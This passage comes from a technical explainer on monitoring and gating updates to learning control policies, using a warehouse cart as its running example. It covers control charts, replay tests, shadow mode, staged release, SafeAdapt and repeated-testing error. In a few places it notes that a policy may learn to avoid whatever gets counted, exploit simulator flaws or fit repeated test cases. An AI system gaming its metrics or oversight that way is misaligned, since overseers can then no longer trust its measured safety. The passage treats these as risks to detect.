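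|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 runs | 360 | 34 |
| 0.04 | 25 runs | 570 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 10 runs | 1,260 | 56 |

At 500 runs a week, the first setting gives a false alarm about every five days and the last about every two and a half weeks. The last setting takes 22 more runs to detect a real problem, a few hours' work for the cart. Most supervisors would probably accept that delay in exchange for fewer needless call-outs. Individual results vary a lot around these averages. In Crowder's simulations of the middle setting, half the false alarms came within about 410 runs, but one in twenty took more than about 1,700.

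Small changes are much harder to detect. For the electronic part, Crowder wanted a median of at least 8,000 items before a false alarm at the normal defect rate of 0.5 per cent. The chosen chart raises an alarm after four defects within about 95 items. If the defect rate doubles to 1 per cent, the median time to detection is 881 items. A cart would need almost two weeks for that many runs, so with weekly updates, a policy with twice the failure rate of the last one would usually be replaced before the chart raised an alarm.

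The actual false-alarm rate can also differ from the calculated one. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested a CUSUM threshold on models for radio networks and found that it met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 configurations. A more cautious threshold-setting method controlled false alarms better but lengthened the detection delay by a median factor of 1.22. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors medical risk models, compared three thresholds over 48 runs, and none detected the change every time. It recommends no default threshold. Operators should instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, calibrate the chart on data from their own site, and recalibrate when the population changes.

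The warehouse operator also has to decide whether to reset the chart's score to zero after each update. Resetting it keeps the old policy's failures from counting against the new one, but a slow decline across many small updates may then never reach the threshold. Keeping two charts, one that resets and one that doesn't, solves this with almost no extra work.

### Interventions as an early warning

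The cage's interventions are a good measure because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose the cart makes 500 runs a week, the cage intervenes in 5 per cent of runs, and the cart hits something once in 10,000 runs. On average, that is 25 runs with an intervention each week and one collision every 20 weeks. If an update doubles both rates, about 50 runs will have an intervention the next week. Chance usually moves a count of 25 by about 5 either way, so the change will be obvious, whereas the operator will wait ten weeks on average for the next collision.

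A safety cage's intervention rate can indicate accident risk only if interventions and accidents have common causes. A policy that approaches people too fast will produce more of both, but one that stacks boxes badly may injure someone without ever triggering a distance limit.

A low intervention rate can be misleading. The warehouse may have been quiet, so the operator should also count interventions per encounter with a person. The cart may be staying just outside the limit all day, in which case the smallest remaining margin on each run is more informative than the number of interventions. Or the policy may have learned to avoid whatever gets counted.

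The cage's sensor may also have failed. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If it drops to 10, the machine can treat the sensor as faulty and alert the operator or rely on other sensors. They add that it is often harder to detect a sensor that reports wrong values on time. For the cart, a daily test with a cardboard figure in a marked aisle would reveal both faults. An unexpected fall in interventions should therefore prompt an inspection, just as a rise does.

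### Has the world changed, or the system?

When an alarm signals that a performance limit has been crossed, the operator needs to know whether reverting to the old policy would help. It will if an update caused the problem, but it may not if the cause is a change in the environment, such as a new floor coating that gets slippery when wet.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes two ways the world can drift. In *data drift*, the inputs change, such as when the warehouse starts stocking taller pallets. In *concept drift*, the right response to the same input changes. For example, a new site rule might give forklifts priority at a junction where carts used to go first. Drift in the system is a policy shift, in which an update changes what the machine does while the world stays the same.

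Replaying fixed test cases can separate the two. The warehouse saves the sensor data from, say, 200 situations, along with the actions an approved policy proposed in each. Every night, it feeds the same data to the current policy and compares the proposed actions with the saved ones.

| | Results in the warehouse are steady | Results in the warehouse are worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Replayed answers are the same** | no sign of drift | the world has probably changed |
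| **Replayed answers differ** | the system has changed, without visible harm so far | suspect the update first |

The replay has to include everything the policy uses, such as the planner's notes, or it will miss changes there. It also tests only software, so worn brakes would look like a change in the world. The cart would stop later even though the policy's outputs in the replay had not changed. A weekly braking test on a marked strip of floor would reveal the wear.

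Replay can detect changes that nobody announced. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online language-model services for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first piece of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when the service hasn't changed, so the team compared averages from successive 24-hour periods. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. A cart whose planner relies on such a service could start behaving differently even though the warehouse hasn't updated anything. The method can't distinguish a new model from new computing equipment, but it costs only about 14 cents a year per service and can show when to run fuller tests.

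A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by a language model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The provider might have changed the model without notice, or the output might have varied as it normally does. Repeating each test case several times helps to distinguish the two.

The main weakness of replay is that the saved situations come from places the system went under the old policy. A new policy could pass all 200 cases and still drive badly on the wet floor by the loading dock, where no one recorded a case.

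Operators can also monitor the inputs for drift, but common tools for this give many false alarms on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them daily for 30 simulated days on census data that had not drifted. The population stability index, which sorts values into bins and compares the share in each, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on 29 days with 100. With 200 records a day, it raised fewer than two alarms. For a cart that makes 100 runs each working day, the index would probably give false alarms almost daily unless the operator combined several days of runs. Another detector, MMD, hardly ever gave a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the changes Singh introduced.

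### NASA's runway monitor

Working in a flight simulator, researchers at NASA and Boeing built a monitor with many such limits for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway, the same task as in Cofer's demonstration. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes the first version, and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a fuller one.

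To set the thresholds, He and colleagues ran the aircraft down the runway from many starting positions and recorded how far it strayed from the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. But they point out that a large threshold could let the aircraft veer off the runway. The operator therefore has to base the threshold on the width of the runway, and can then use the success rate to judge whether the network is good enough to use there.

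Many of their limits include a time window, because short errors do little harm and would otherwise cause constant alarms:

- If the aircraft points more than 10 degrees away from the runway's direction, it must return to within 8 degrees in about ten seconds.
- The network's estimate of that angle may leave its normal range for less than two seconds, and no more than three times in 20 seconds.
- The aircraft should reach the end of the runway within four to five minutes.

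If the network breaks a limit, the later monitor first checks whether a second network can do the job. For example, one network performed better overall but was more sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the camera lens, so the monitor switches to the other network when dirt appears there. If neither is good enough, a conventional fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often the monitor may switch back and forth. Although this rule is meant to prevent chatter, it is similar to the intervention limit proposed for the cart.

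One rule allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. The network was trained on images taken at 9:00. Earlier images were too dark for it, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and caused errors. With the 40-foot limit, the network's success rate dropped sharply after 14:00.

This daylight rule depends on what one network had learned. A network retrained on afternoon images might not need it, while a bad update might fail at ten in the morning, when the rule permits operation. The rules for switching between the two networks have the same weakness. As with Chakraborty's monitor, engineers would have to repeat the analysis after every update. A single simulated run takes about three minutes, so one simulator could complete about 160 runs in an eight-hour night. But the limit on distance from the centreline, like Cofer's position monitors, would remain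 valid for any network.

### Harm that can't wait for a count

A performance limit can't prevent the first accident, and even the fastest chart above signals a problem only after two bad runs. That is acceptable if a bad run means that a packer had to step aside, but not if it means a crushed foot. The "contact with a person" limit acts after a single event, but that event can already injure someone.

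Slow responses add to the damage. Suppose a bad update reaches all 50 carts and raises the rate of bad runs to 6 per cent. The pooled chart would detect it within the hour. But if a manager has to approve the return to the old policy and doesn't do so until the next day, the carts make about 3,600 more runs, over 200 of them bad. The operator should let the system restrict or revert itself without approval, and require a person's approval only to lift the restriction.

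To prevent irreversible harm, the operator has to rely on the cage, physical barriers and tests run before an update goes live. The operator can still set a performance limit on events that tend to come before such harm, such as hard braking close to a person.

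## Deciding whether an update may take effect

A performance limit reveals a bad update only after the machine has worked with it for a while. An update gate is meant to catch it earlier. The system holds back a changed policy until it passes a series of checks, and keeps the old policy ready in case the checks were wrong.

A full gate has six steps. The engineers limit how far the policy may move in one update, rerun the safety-critical cases, and test the policy in simulation. Then they run it on a working machine without giving it control, release it to a few machines, and keep a way to restore the previous version. The quickest steps come first, so a clearly bad update fails within minutes, before it runs on a machine near people.

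If a cart learns continuously, there is no fixed version for the gate to test. Its engineers can let a copy of the policy learn while a frozen version drives the cart. Once a week, they can send the learning copy through the gate, along with frozen copies of the planner's notes and the sensor calibration.

Nguyen and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey of self-evolving humanoid robots, arrange similar checks in layers. A *trust region* limits the size of the change. The next layers test the update in simulation, check that no safety-critical skill has got worse, and check that the robot's goals still match what its operators and users want. A *human envelope* surrounds these layers and is the only one that still works once an update has taken effect. It lets people pause the updating, restore a known-good version and put some components off limits.

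None of the six steps corresponds to the check on goals. A cart that adjusts its own reward would need that check, because a policy can pass every driving test while its training makes it favour speed a little more each week. If the reward is written as code, a person can read what changed.

### Limiting the size of the change

The limit can apply to the policy's parameters or to its behaviour. To limit behaviour, the warehouse could replay its 200 saved situations and require that the proposed acceleration change by no more than 0.2 m/s² on average and 1 m/s² in any one situation. It needs both limits because a large change in one situation barely affects the average. If the new policy accelerates at 0.5 m/s² in just one situation where the old one braked at 1 m/s², the average changes by less than 0.01 m/s².

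This step catches corrupted files and training runs that failed badly. It also keeps a harmful change small enough to notice and reverse, which is the main reason Nguyen and colleagues give for it. But small changes can still be harmful. If the policy only slightly preferred braking to holding its speed, a tiny shift in its parameters can reverse the choice. Small changes also accumulate, so engineers should measure the distance from the last fully tested version as well as from the previous version.

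The limit can change over time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot with a new gripper, whose internal model still describes the old one. The gate should allow only small corrections to the robot's grasp at first, and larger ones as its predictions improve. The same rule could apply to the cart after a change of brakes.

### Rerunning the safety-critical cases

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The skills most at risk may be the ones the machine rarely uses. If no one has lain down in an aisle all year, an autonomous cart's recent data contains no examples of stopping for a person on the floor, and training on that data doesn't reward the cart for keeping that skill.

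A regression test reruns old cases to see whether the new policy still handles them. Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter rule, *monotonicity*, under which an update may never worsen a protected set of safety measures. They know of no humanoid system that enforces it. They also point out that a robot has to forget outdated knowledge. The protected set should therefore cover skills such as stopping for a person, but not a route past shelves that managers have since moved.

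Averages are a poor substitute for such a list. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when gains on failed tasks outweigh possible losses on the rest. Suppose the cart fails 10 per cent of its jobs, and an update may change its score on the other 90 per cent by an average of 2 points out of 100. If those changes are all for the worse, the overall score falls by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so the update must improve the failed jobs by more than 18 points on average to produce a net gain.

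This rule is sensible for deliveries, but it becomes harder to satisfy as the cart improves. Once the cart fails fewer than about 2 per cent of its jobs, even an update that fixed every failure couldn't pass. The rule checks only the total, so a policy that delivered many more parcels but stopped for slightly fewer people could satisfy it. The warehouse should therefore also require the policy to pass every case on the safety list.

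The number of test cases to rerun depends on the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends first analysing the change's impact, then running a few targeted tests if the change is minor or re-evaluating the whole system if core behaviour has changed.

Regression tests miss any danger that nobody has listed. Engineers can roughly gauge how much the tests miss from the *safety-regression rate*, Nguyen and colleagues' term for the share of updates after which the robot is outside its permitted region. If later checks find that 3 of 60 nightly updates broke a protected rule, the rate is 5 per cent. A rising rate points to a problem in the training process, even if the operator caught and reversed each bad update.

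### Testing in simulation

In a simulator, unlike in a replay, the policy's decisions affect what happens next. If it enters an aisle too fast, the simulation continues from that speed. Engineers can also simulate events they would never stage on the floor, such as a child running out or a brake failing halfway through a stop.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends adding faults such as biased sensors, late data and weak motors to tests, and grouping the resulting cases by cause. A thousand versions of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a shelf test that one danger thoroughly but leave others, such as wet floors, untested.

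The main weakness of simulated tests is that the simulator can be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues worry particularly about a robot's outdated model of its body, because the mistake affects every check that uses the model. Suppose the simulated cart brakes at 2 m/s², but wear has reduced the real cart's braking to 1.7 m/s². From 2 m/s, the real cart needs almost 1.2 metres to stop, while the simulated one needs 1 metre. A policy that leaves 10 centimetres to spare in every simulated test would therefore make the real cart hit obstacles. The weekly braking test described earlier should therefore update the simulator as well as alert the operator.

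A policy may have learned to exploit flaws in the simulator it was trained in. Testing it in a different simulator, or at least with different friction and delays, makes this easier to detect.

### A trial run without control

Next, the new policy runs on a working cart while the old one drives. Both receive the same live sensor data. The software logs the new policy's commands without carrying them out. Many engineers call this *shadow mode*.

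This exposes the policy to real glare, dust and sensor noise at no risk to anyone. It also shows whether the policy can produce proposals fast enough on the cart's own computer. The engineers can pass each proposal through a copy of the cage and count how many the cage would have changed. If the old policy triggers five interventions a day and the new one would have triggered 30, they can send the update back for more training.

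However, the count can be misleadingly low. Suppose the new policy would have entered an aisle at 2 m/s, but the old one enters at 1.2 m/s. Every later reading comes from the slower cart, so the new policy's proposals look mild. If the new policy would have turned down the aisle behind the canteen, the trial shows that decision but not what would have happened there. It also doesn't show how people would react. Engineers can partly make up for this by starting a simulation at each point where the two policies disagree.

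### Release to a few machines

The new policy now controls a cart for the first time. The warehouse could start with one cart out of 50, on a quiet shift with a supervisor nearby, then move to five carts and finally to all of them, provided the carts stay within the performance limits at each stage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats a software change as possibly invalidating the old safety claim, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring whether the car's performance on the road meets the measures used to approve it.

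A limited release reduces the damage a bad update can do. In the earlier example, a manager's delay in approving the return to the old policy led to over 200 bad runs across 50 carts. If only one cart had received the update, the same delay would have caused about four bad runs.

Testing an update on one cart produces evidence slowly, because one cart makes too few runs in a week to reveal a rare failure. Some problems also appear only when several carts have the update. For example, two updated carts might meet at a junction and each wait for the other. If the supervisor limits the trial cart to 1 m/s, the trial is safer but doesn't test the new policy at full speed.

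### Rollback and the physical floor

Rollback restores an earlier version that worked, but restoring the old policy file may not be enough. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, a paper on agents that revise the software around a fixed model, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue that recovery must also cover skills, memories and stored data derived from the faulty version. If the cart's planner wrote "corner by the dock is always clear" in its notes under the bad policy, the restored policy could read that note and act on it.

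The stored version must also still suit the building. If it dates from before the shelves moved, it may be worse than the faulty update, so the operator should rerun the safety-critical cases on it whenever the site changes. The operator should also review the training process, which may produce the same bad update the following night if its data and settings stay the same.

Wei and colleagues point out that rolling back software changes a robot's future commands but can't reverse wear, deformation or injury. They recommend keeping emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the part of the system that updates can change. For the cart, this means keeping them in the cage.

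Nguyen and colleagues place a separate physical safety floor beneath their layers in case all of them fail. Their example is SafeFall, a program for humanoids that runs beside the main controller and predicts falls. It takes over only when a fall is imminent and unavoidable, then delays the impact, spreads the force and shields the robot's fragile parts. Its developers tested it on a full-size humanoid, using a rope to make the robot fall at 3 m/s. Nguyen and colleagues don't count it as a layer of admission, because it plays no part in deciding whether an update goes ahead.

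SafeFall mainly protects the robot. Someone next to a falling humanoid needs distance or a barrier, and someone in front of the cart needs the emergency brake and a soft bumper. SafeFall's protective movements also come from a learned policy, so engineers would have to exclude that policy from updates. Otherwise, an update could change the minimum protection along with the rest of the system.

### SafeAdapt: keeping updates inside a certified box

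The gate tests an update after training. In *SAFEADAPT* (April 2026), Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker instead restrict the training itself so that it can't produce a policy that is unsafe on the old task. They object to relying on shields alone because a shield may hide that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely.

In this method, engineers first go through every state and label each action that could lead to harm in the next step. States with at least one such action are *safety-critical*, and the policy must choose a safe action in all of them.

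The policy assigns each action a probability, and the safety score of a state is the total probability of its safe actions. Suppose the cart is at the corner by the loading dock and can brake, hold its speed, turn or speed up. Only speeding up is unsafe. Here are three possible policies:

| | Brake | Hold | Turn | Speed up | Safety score | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.78 | brake |
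| Policy B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | brake |
| Policy C | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.72 | speed up |

With three safe actions, the score must exceed 0.75. If the three have a total probability above 0.75, at least one of them has more than 0.25 and speeding up has less than 0.25, so the most probable action must be safe. For M safe actions, the same argument gives a threshold of M/(1 + M). If M differs between states, SafeAdapt applies the threshold for the largest M to all of them.

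Policy A passes. Policies B and C have the same score and both fail, although B would brake. The test can therefore reject a safe policy, but it never accepts an unsafe one. The score is useful because it changes smoothly with the parameters, which allows an efficient search for safe ones.

Next, SafeAdapt sets a range around each of the old policy's parameters, such as 0.80 plus or minus 0.05. Together, these ranges define a box of possible policies. The software then passes the ranges, instead of single numbers, through every layer of the neural network. For example, a parameter between 0.75 and 0.85, multiplied by an input of 2, gives a result between 1.5 and 1.7. This calculation produces a lower bound on the safety score of every policy in the box. SafeAdapt looks for the largest box for which this bound stays above the threshold in every safety-critical state.

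Training on the new task can then use any ordinary gradient-based method, provided the software clips every parameter back into its range after each step. For a parameter with an upper limit of 0.85, if a step moves it from 0.80 to 0.91, clipping sets it to 0.85. If the step moves it to 0.83, clipping leaves it unchanged. The action filter limits accelerations in a similar way. Because the ranges stay fixed, any number of updates is as safe on the old task as a single update.

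#### The Frozen Lake results

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The agent learned one arrangement of holes, then retrained on another. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with *elastic weight consolidation*, a standard method for reducing forgetting that penalizes changes to parameters that mattered to the old task. The penalty grows with the square of the change, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

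They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds on a grid of four by four squares:

| Policy | Safety-critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
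| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

All three methods mastered the new task, so testing on that task alone wouldn't have distinguished them. The row for ordinary retraining also shows why a high pass rate on critical cases isn't enough. The policy chose safely in 88 per cent of the dangerous states, yet nine runs in ten ended in a hole, because a single wrong choice along the route can cause a fall.

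SafeAdapt's advantage was less clear in a second game, in which an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. None of the methods led the agent to a poisoned apple on the old task, although ordinary retraining and elastic weight consolidation left unsafe choices in 7 per cent of the critical states. With SafeAdapt, the agent's average reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate covers only safety, so it doesn't prevent the agent from getting worse at the old task.

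#### What the certificate leaves out

SafeAdapt needs a complete list of dangerous states, which exists for these tiny worlds but not for a cart with cameras and continuously varying speed. The ranges also become less precise as they pass through more layers, so a larger network may get a box too small to learn in. SafeAdapt may have shown this trade-off between safety and learning on an eight-by-eight lake, where it reached the new goal in 88 per cent of runs and the other methods reached it in all of them. But it was safe on the old task in every run, compared with 12 per cent of runs for elastic weight consolidation and none for ordinary retraining.

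The labels have to be correct, and they cover only the next step. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving them from a shield, which covers more steps. The warehouse's coarse grid could supply the labels.

The guarantee also assumes *greedy* action choice, meaning that the policy always takes its most probable action. Many learning systems instead pick actions at random, according to their probabilities, to explore. If Policy A did this, it would speed up at the corner on 22 per cent of visits, despite its certificate.

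Finally, the certificate covers only the old task. On the new lake, the agent learned to avoid the holes because falling in earned no reward, but it isn't proven to avoid them every time. If a warehouse rearranged its shelves and retrained its carts with SafeAdapt, the certificate would cover only the old layout. That is still useful if the carts also work in an unchanged hall, but the new layout needs the cage and the rest of the gate.

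### How mistakes add up over many updates

A 5 per cent chance that the gate wrongly passes a bad update may be acceptable for one update. Over 20 bad updates, the chance of letting at least one through is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the mistakes are independent. A system that proposes an update every night could produce 20 bad ones within a few months.

Many self-improving agents use a much weaker gate than this and keep any change that raises the test score. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this rule on language-model agents that edited their own instructions. Between 30 and 42 per cent of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. When no large improvement was available, agents using the rule still adopted 13 to 21 useless changes per run, and the weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

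PACE replaces the rule with a kind of bet. It gives the old and new versions the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. A change that doesn't help has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. ZayxShawn acknowledges that this limit applies to each change separately. Over a long series of bad changes, the chance of accepting at least one can therefore again reach 64 per cent.

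#### A shrinking allowance

One remedy is to set a total allowed chance of passing a bad update across the whole series, and give each update a smaller share of it than the last. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give update number t a share of 1/[t(t + 1)], which is a half, then a sixth, then a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow, so with a total of 5 per cent, the chance of ever passing a bad update is at most 5 per cent.

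Each update has to pass a harder test than the one before. Suppose a bad update is one that drops its load at least once in 1,000 runs, and the gate demands an unbroken series of clean simulated runs:

| Update | Allowed chance of a wrong pass | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | about 3,690 |
| 2 | 0.83% | about 4,790 |
| 5 | 0.17% | about 6,390 |
| 20 | 0.012% | about 9,030 |

The gate rejects more good updates as the required number of runs grows. This is a bigger drawback than the extra computing time, because the number of runs grows slowly. A policy that drops a load once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than required, but it has only a 69 per cent chance of passing as the first update and 41 per cent as the twentieth. If the operator knows in advance that there will be 20 updates, giving each an equal share of 0.25 per cent is simpler and requires about 5,990 clean runs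 every time. As with performance limits, updating less often helps.

#### Fresh test data

The calculation assumes that each update is tested on new cases. If training uses scores from the same cases every week, it gradually fits the policy to those cases, and the scores rise without any real improvement. Wei and colleagues therefore require new, independent tasks at every gate, and again for any edit that uses the test results. The warehouse could reserve some of each week's recorded situations for testing and never train on them.

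Sun and colleagues offer an alternative for when new data is scarce. Their gate reuses one test set, but the training process receives only a pass or fail for each update, never a score. Even a pass or fail reveals a little about the test set, so they shrink the allowance further, based on the number of possible sequences of past decisions. They tested the gate on a program that predicts forest types, with a language model proposing changes for 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, keeping the best-scoring change led to about 390 accepted changes, of which 75 were not real improvements. The gate accepted about 96, all of them real improvements, and the final accuracy was practically the same. This is encouraging, but classifying forests is very different from driving a cart, and the method can't correct for test cases that don't resemble the warehouse.

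#### Small losses that the gate permits

Performance can decline even if every update passes the gate without a statistical error. Suppose the gate allows each update to reduce clearance around people by up to 2 centimetres, because differences that small are hard to measure. If each update is compared only with the one before, the cart could be passing people 40 centimetres closer after 20 updates.

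Researchers who study medical software call this *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a developer whose models got slightly worse with every version. The decline continued when a gate compared each new model only with the latest approved one, but stayed under control when gates compared it with all previously approved versions. The cart's engineers should at least compare every update with the first approved policy.

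They can't rely on that policy's old scores, though. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that standard corrections for repeated testing hold only if the data keeps the same distribution over time, and a warehouse's data changes because it is busier in December than in June. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which concerns software that analyses data, avoids comparing scores from different times. Its method freezes each update, then draws new test data and runs both the update and a fixed reference on it. The warehouse could do the same by running both its first approved policy and the new one through this week's simulated cases.

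## What a policy shift can break, and how it shows

An update gate tests a new policy only in situations its engineers thought of, so a policy can pass and still lead the machine into situations its limits don't suit. The cage's guarantee depends on conditions such as strong brakes, accurate sensors and a backup that can handle the situation. A policy shift can break any of these conditions without changing the cage, though most of these failures leave some trace before anyone gets hurt.

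### The wet aisle

Suppose the warehouse cart's latest policy has found a shortcut through an aisle that the old policy never used. The floor there is wet, so the brakes, which the engineers guarantee at 2 m/s² on dry concrete, manage only 1 m/s². The cage still brakes when the measured distance to an obstacle falls to 1.5 metres. From 2 m/s, the cart now needs:

- 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres during the delay
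- 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.0 metres while braking
- 0.1 metres for the sensor error

The total is 2.5 metres, one metre more than the cage allows. In the worst case, the sensor reads 1.5 metres when a person is 1.4 metres away, and the cart covers 0.4 metres before the brakes engage. It then brakes over the remaining metre and hits the person at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1), or about 1.4 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy.

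The cage hasn't changed and the proof behind it is still correct, but the proof assumes braking of at least 2 m/s². The update has taken the cart to a place where that assumption is false, so the guarantee no longer holds there, even though the limit is the same.

An updated policy can lengthen the cart's braking distance without taking it anywhere new. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists payloads and tools among the things that alter a robot's braking distance. If the cart's brakes supply a fixed force and the updated policy learns to carry loads that double the total mass, its deceleration falls to 1 m/s² on a dry floor it has used for years.

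A casual test could miss the problem. Suppose the cart has the action filter with α = 1, and someone drives it towards a pallet at the far end of the wet aisle. The filter starts slowing the cart 3.5 metres away and never commands much more than 1 m/s² of braking, which the wet floor can just about supply, so the cart stops and passes the test. If a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead of a cart at full speed, the filter commands 2 m/s², but the floor can supply only half of that.

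The clearest sign is in the braking record. Whenever the cart brakes hard, its computer can compare the measured deceleration with the deceleration the cage commanded. If the measured value in one aisle is only about half the commanded value, that aisle should be closed at once. Engineers can get an even earlier sign, before the cart has braked for anyone, by using simulated runs to list the places where the new policy drives and the old one didn't.

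### Longer distances, closed aisles and adaptive limits

Several remedies would prevent the collision in the wet aisle. Each depends on a new assumption:

| Remedy | Cost | When the cart can still hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| Use 2.5 metres everywhere | an extra metre of clear floor in every dry aisle | the floor is worse than wet, for example oily |
| Close the wet aisle to carts | the shortcut | the water spreads, or the cart misjudges its position |
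| Cap the speed there at 1.4 m/s | slower trips | the same cases |
| Let the cage choose 1.5 or 2.5 metres | a way to measure grip, and the work of verifying it | the cage mistakes a wet floor for a dry one |

Closing the aisle works against every future policy, provided the cage enforces the closure. But the cage has to recognise the boundary, which is harder on a road than in a warehouse. Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a later recall of all 4,488 of the company's vehicles, again after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes. A warehouse can put a physical barrier across the aisle so that the closure doesn't depend on the cart's perception.

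The German research organisation Fraunhofer favours adaptive limits. Its *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) compares fixed safeguards such as RSS to the light barriers around factory machines, and argues that the braking value in RSS should differ between dry, puddled and snowy roads. Engineers would still write the rules and prove in advance which values are safe in which conditions. Fraunhofer also warns that the more of this reasoning the system does itself, the less likely it is that anyone can assure its safety.

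Grip is hard to measure because a cart that brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², slows down equally well on wet and dry concrete. Weeks of gentle driving therefore give no information about how well it would stop in an emergency. To measure grip, the cart would have to brake hard on purpose at the entrance to each aisle, or carry a moisture sensor.

### Margins measured under the old policy

For some machines, engineers can't calculate a worst case from physics. They can instead measure how wrong their model is. They run the machine many times, record the largest gap between predicted and actual motion in each run, and choose an allowance r that covers, say, 90 per cent of runs. Statisticians call this method *conformal prediction*. A robust action filter then requires

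predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + r‖∇h‖

where h is the safety margin, as before, and ‖∇h‖ is how steeply it changes as the state changes. The method needs few assumptions, but one of them is that new runs resemble the recorded ones. An update can break that assumption.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the filter itself causes the failure. A machine's position x must not fall below 0. The engineers' model wrongly predicts that a positive command u increases x, when in reality dx/dt = −(1 + x)u. During the measurements, the policy always sends u = −0.3, which happens to move the machine away from the boundary, so every run is safe. Over two seconds, the model's error stays below about 1.34 in 90 per cent of runs.

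The engineers put this allowance into the filter. The filter now sends positive commands to protect the margin, but these drive the machine towards the boundary. The error is at least 2.5 from the start, and every run leaves the safe set within a second. Any ordinary test would expose a mistake this crude. In the milder case of the wet aisle, nobody measured the error because the old policy never went where the error mattered.

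The proposed remedy is to enlarge the allowance before each update:

new allowance ≥ measured error bound + β × largest change in the action

Here β is the most error that each unit of change in the policy's actions can add. If the measured bound is 0.2 m/s², the update changes the commanded acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², and β is 0.5, the allowance must be at least 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 m/s². Raising the allowance also changes what the filter does, so the calculation has to find a value that is still large enough after that change.

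This restores the guarantee, with a stated probability, but the calculated β grows exponentially with the length of the run. If it doubled every second, it would be about a thousand times larger for an eleven-second run than for a one-second run. The method therefore suits short manoeuvres. An eight-hour shift would need either a different approach or a β estimated from data, which lowers confidence in the result.

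Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested three ways of setting the allowance on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles. The target was to cover the error in 90 per cent of runs:

| Allowance | Runs in which it covered the error |
|---|---|
| Measured once, then kept | 66.8% |
| Measured again after each update | 87.2% |
| Measured again and enlarged | 99.8% |

Yet the robot stayed safe in every run with all three, even though the first two had lost their guarantee. The cart might likewise use the wet aisle for months before someone steps out in front of it, so an accident-free record is weak evidence that a guarantee still holds.

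#### When people react to the new policy

An update can also change how people near the machine behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*, because the machine's own controller causes it. For example, the cart's 3.2-metre limit assumes that people walk at 1.4 metres per second, which takes them 1.7 metres in the 1.2 seconds the cart needs to stop. If a more assertive policy makes people run across the cart's path at 3 metres per second, they cover 3.6 metres in that time.

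Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's prediction did not account for that reaction. A safety radius of about 0.54 metres, measured once at the beginning, covered almost none of the pedestrian's actual paths, against a target of 90 per cent. When the radius included an allowance for each update, it settled at about 0.78 metres and met the target.

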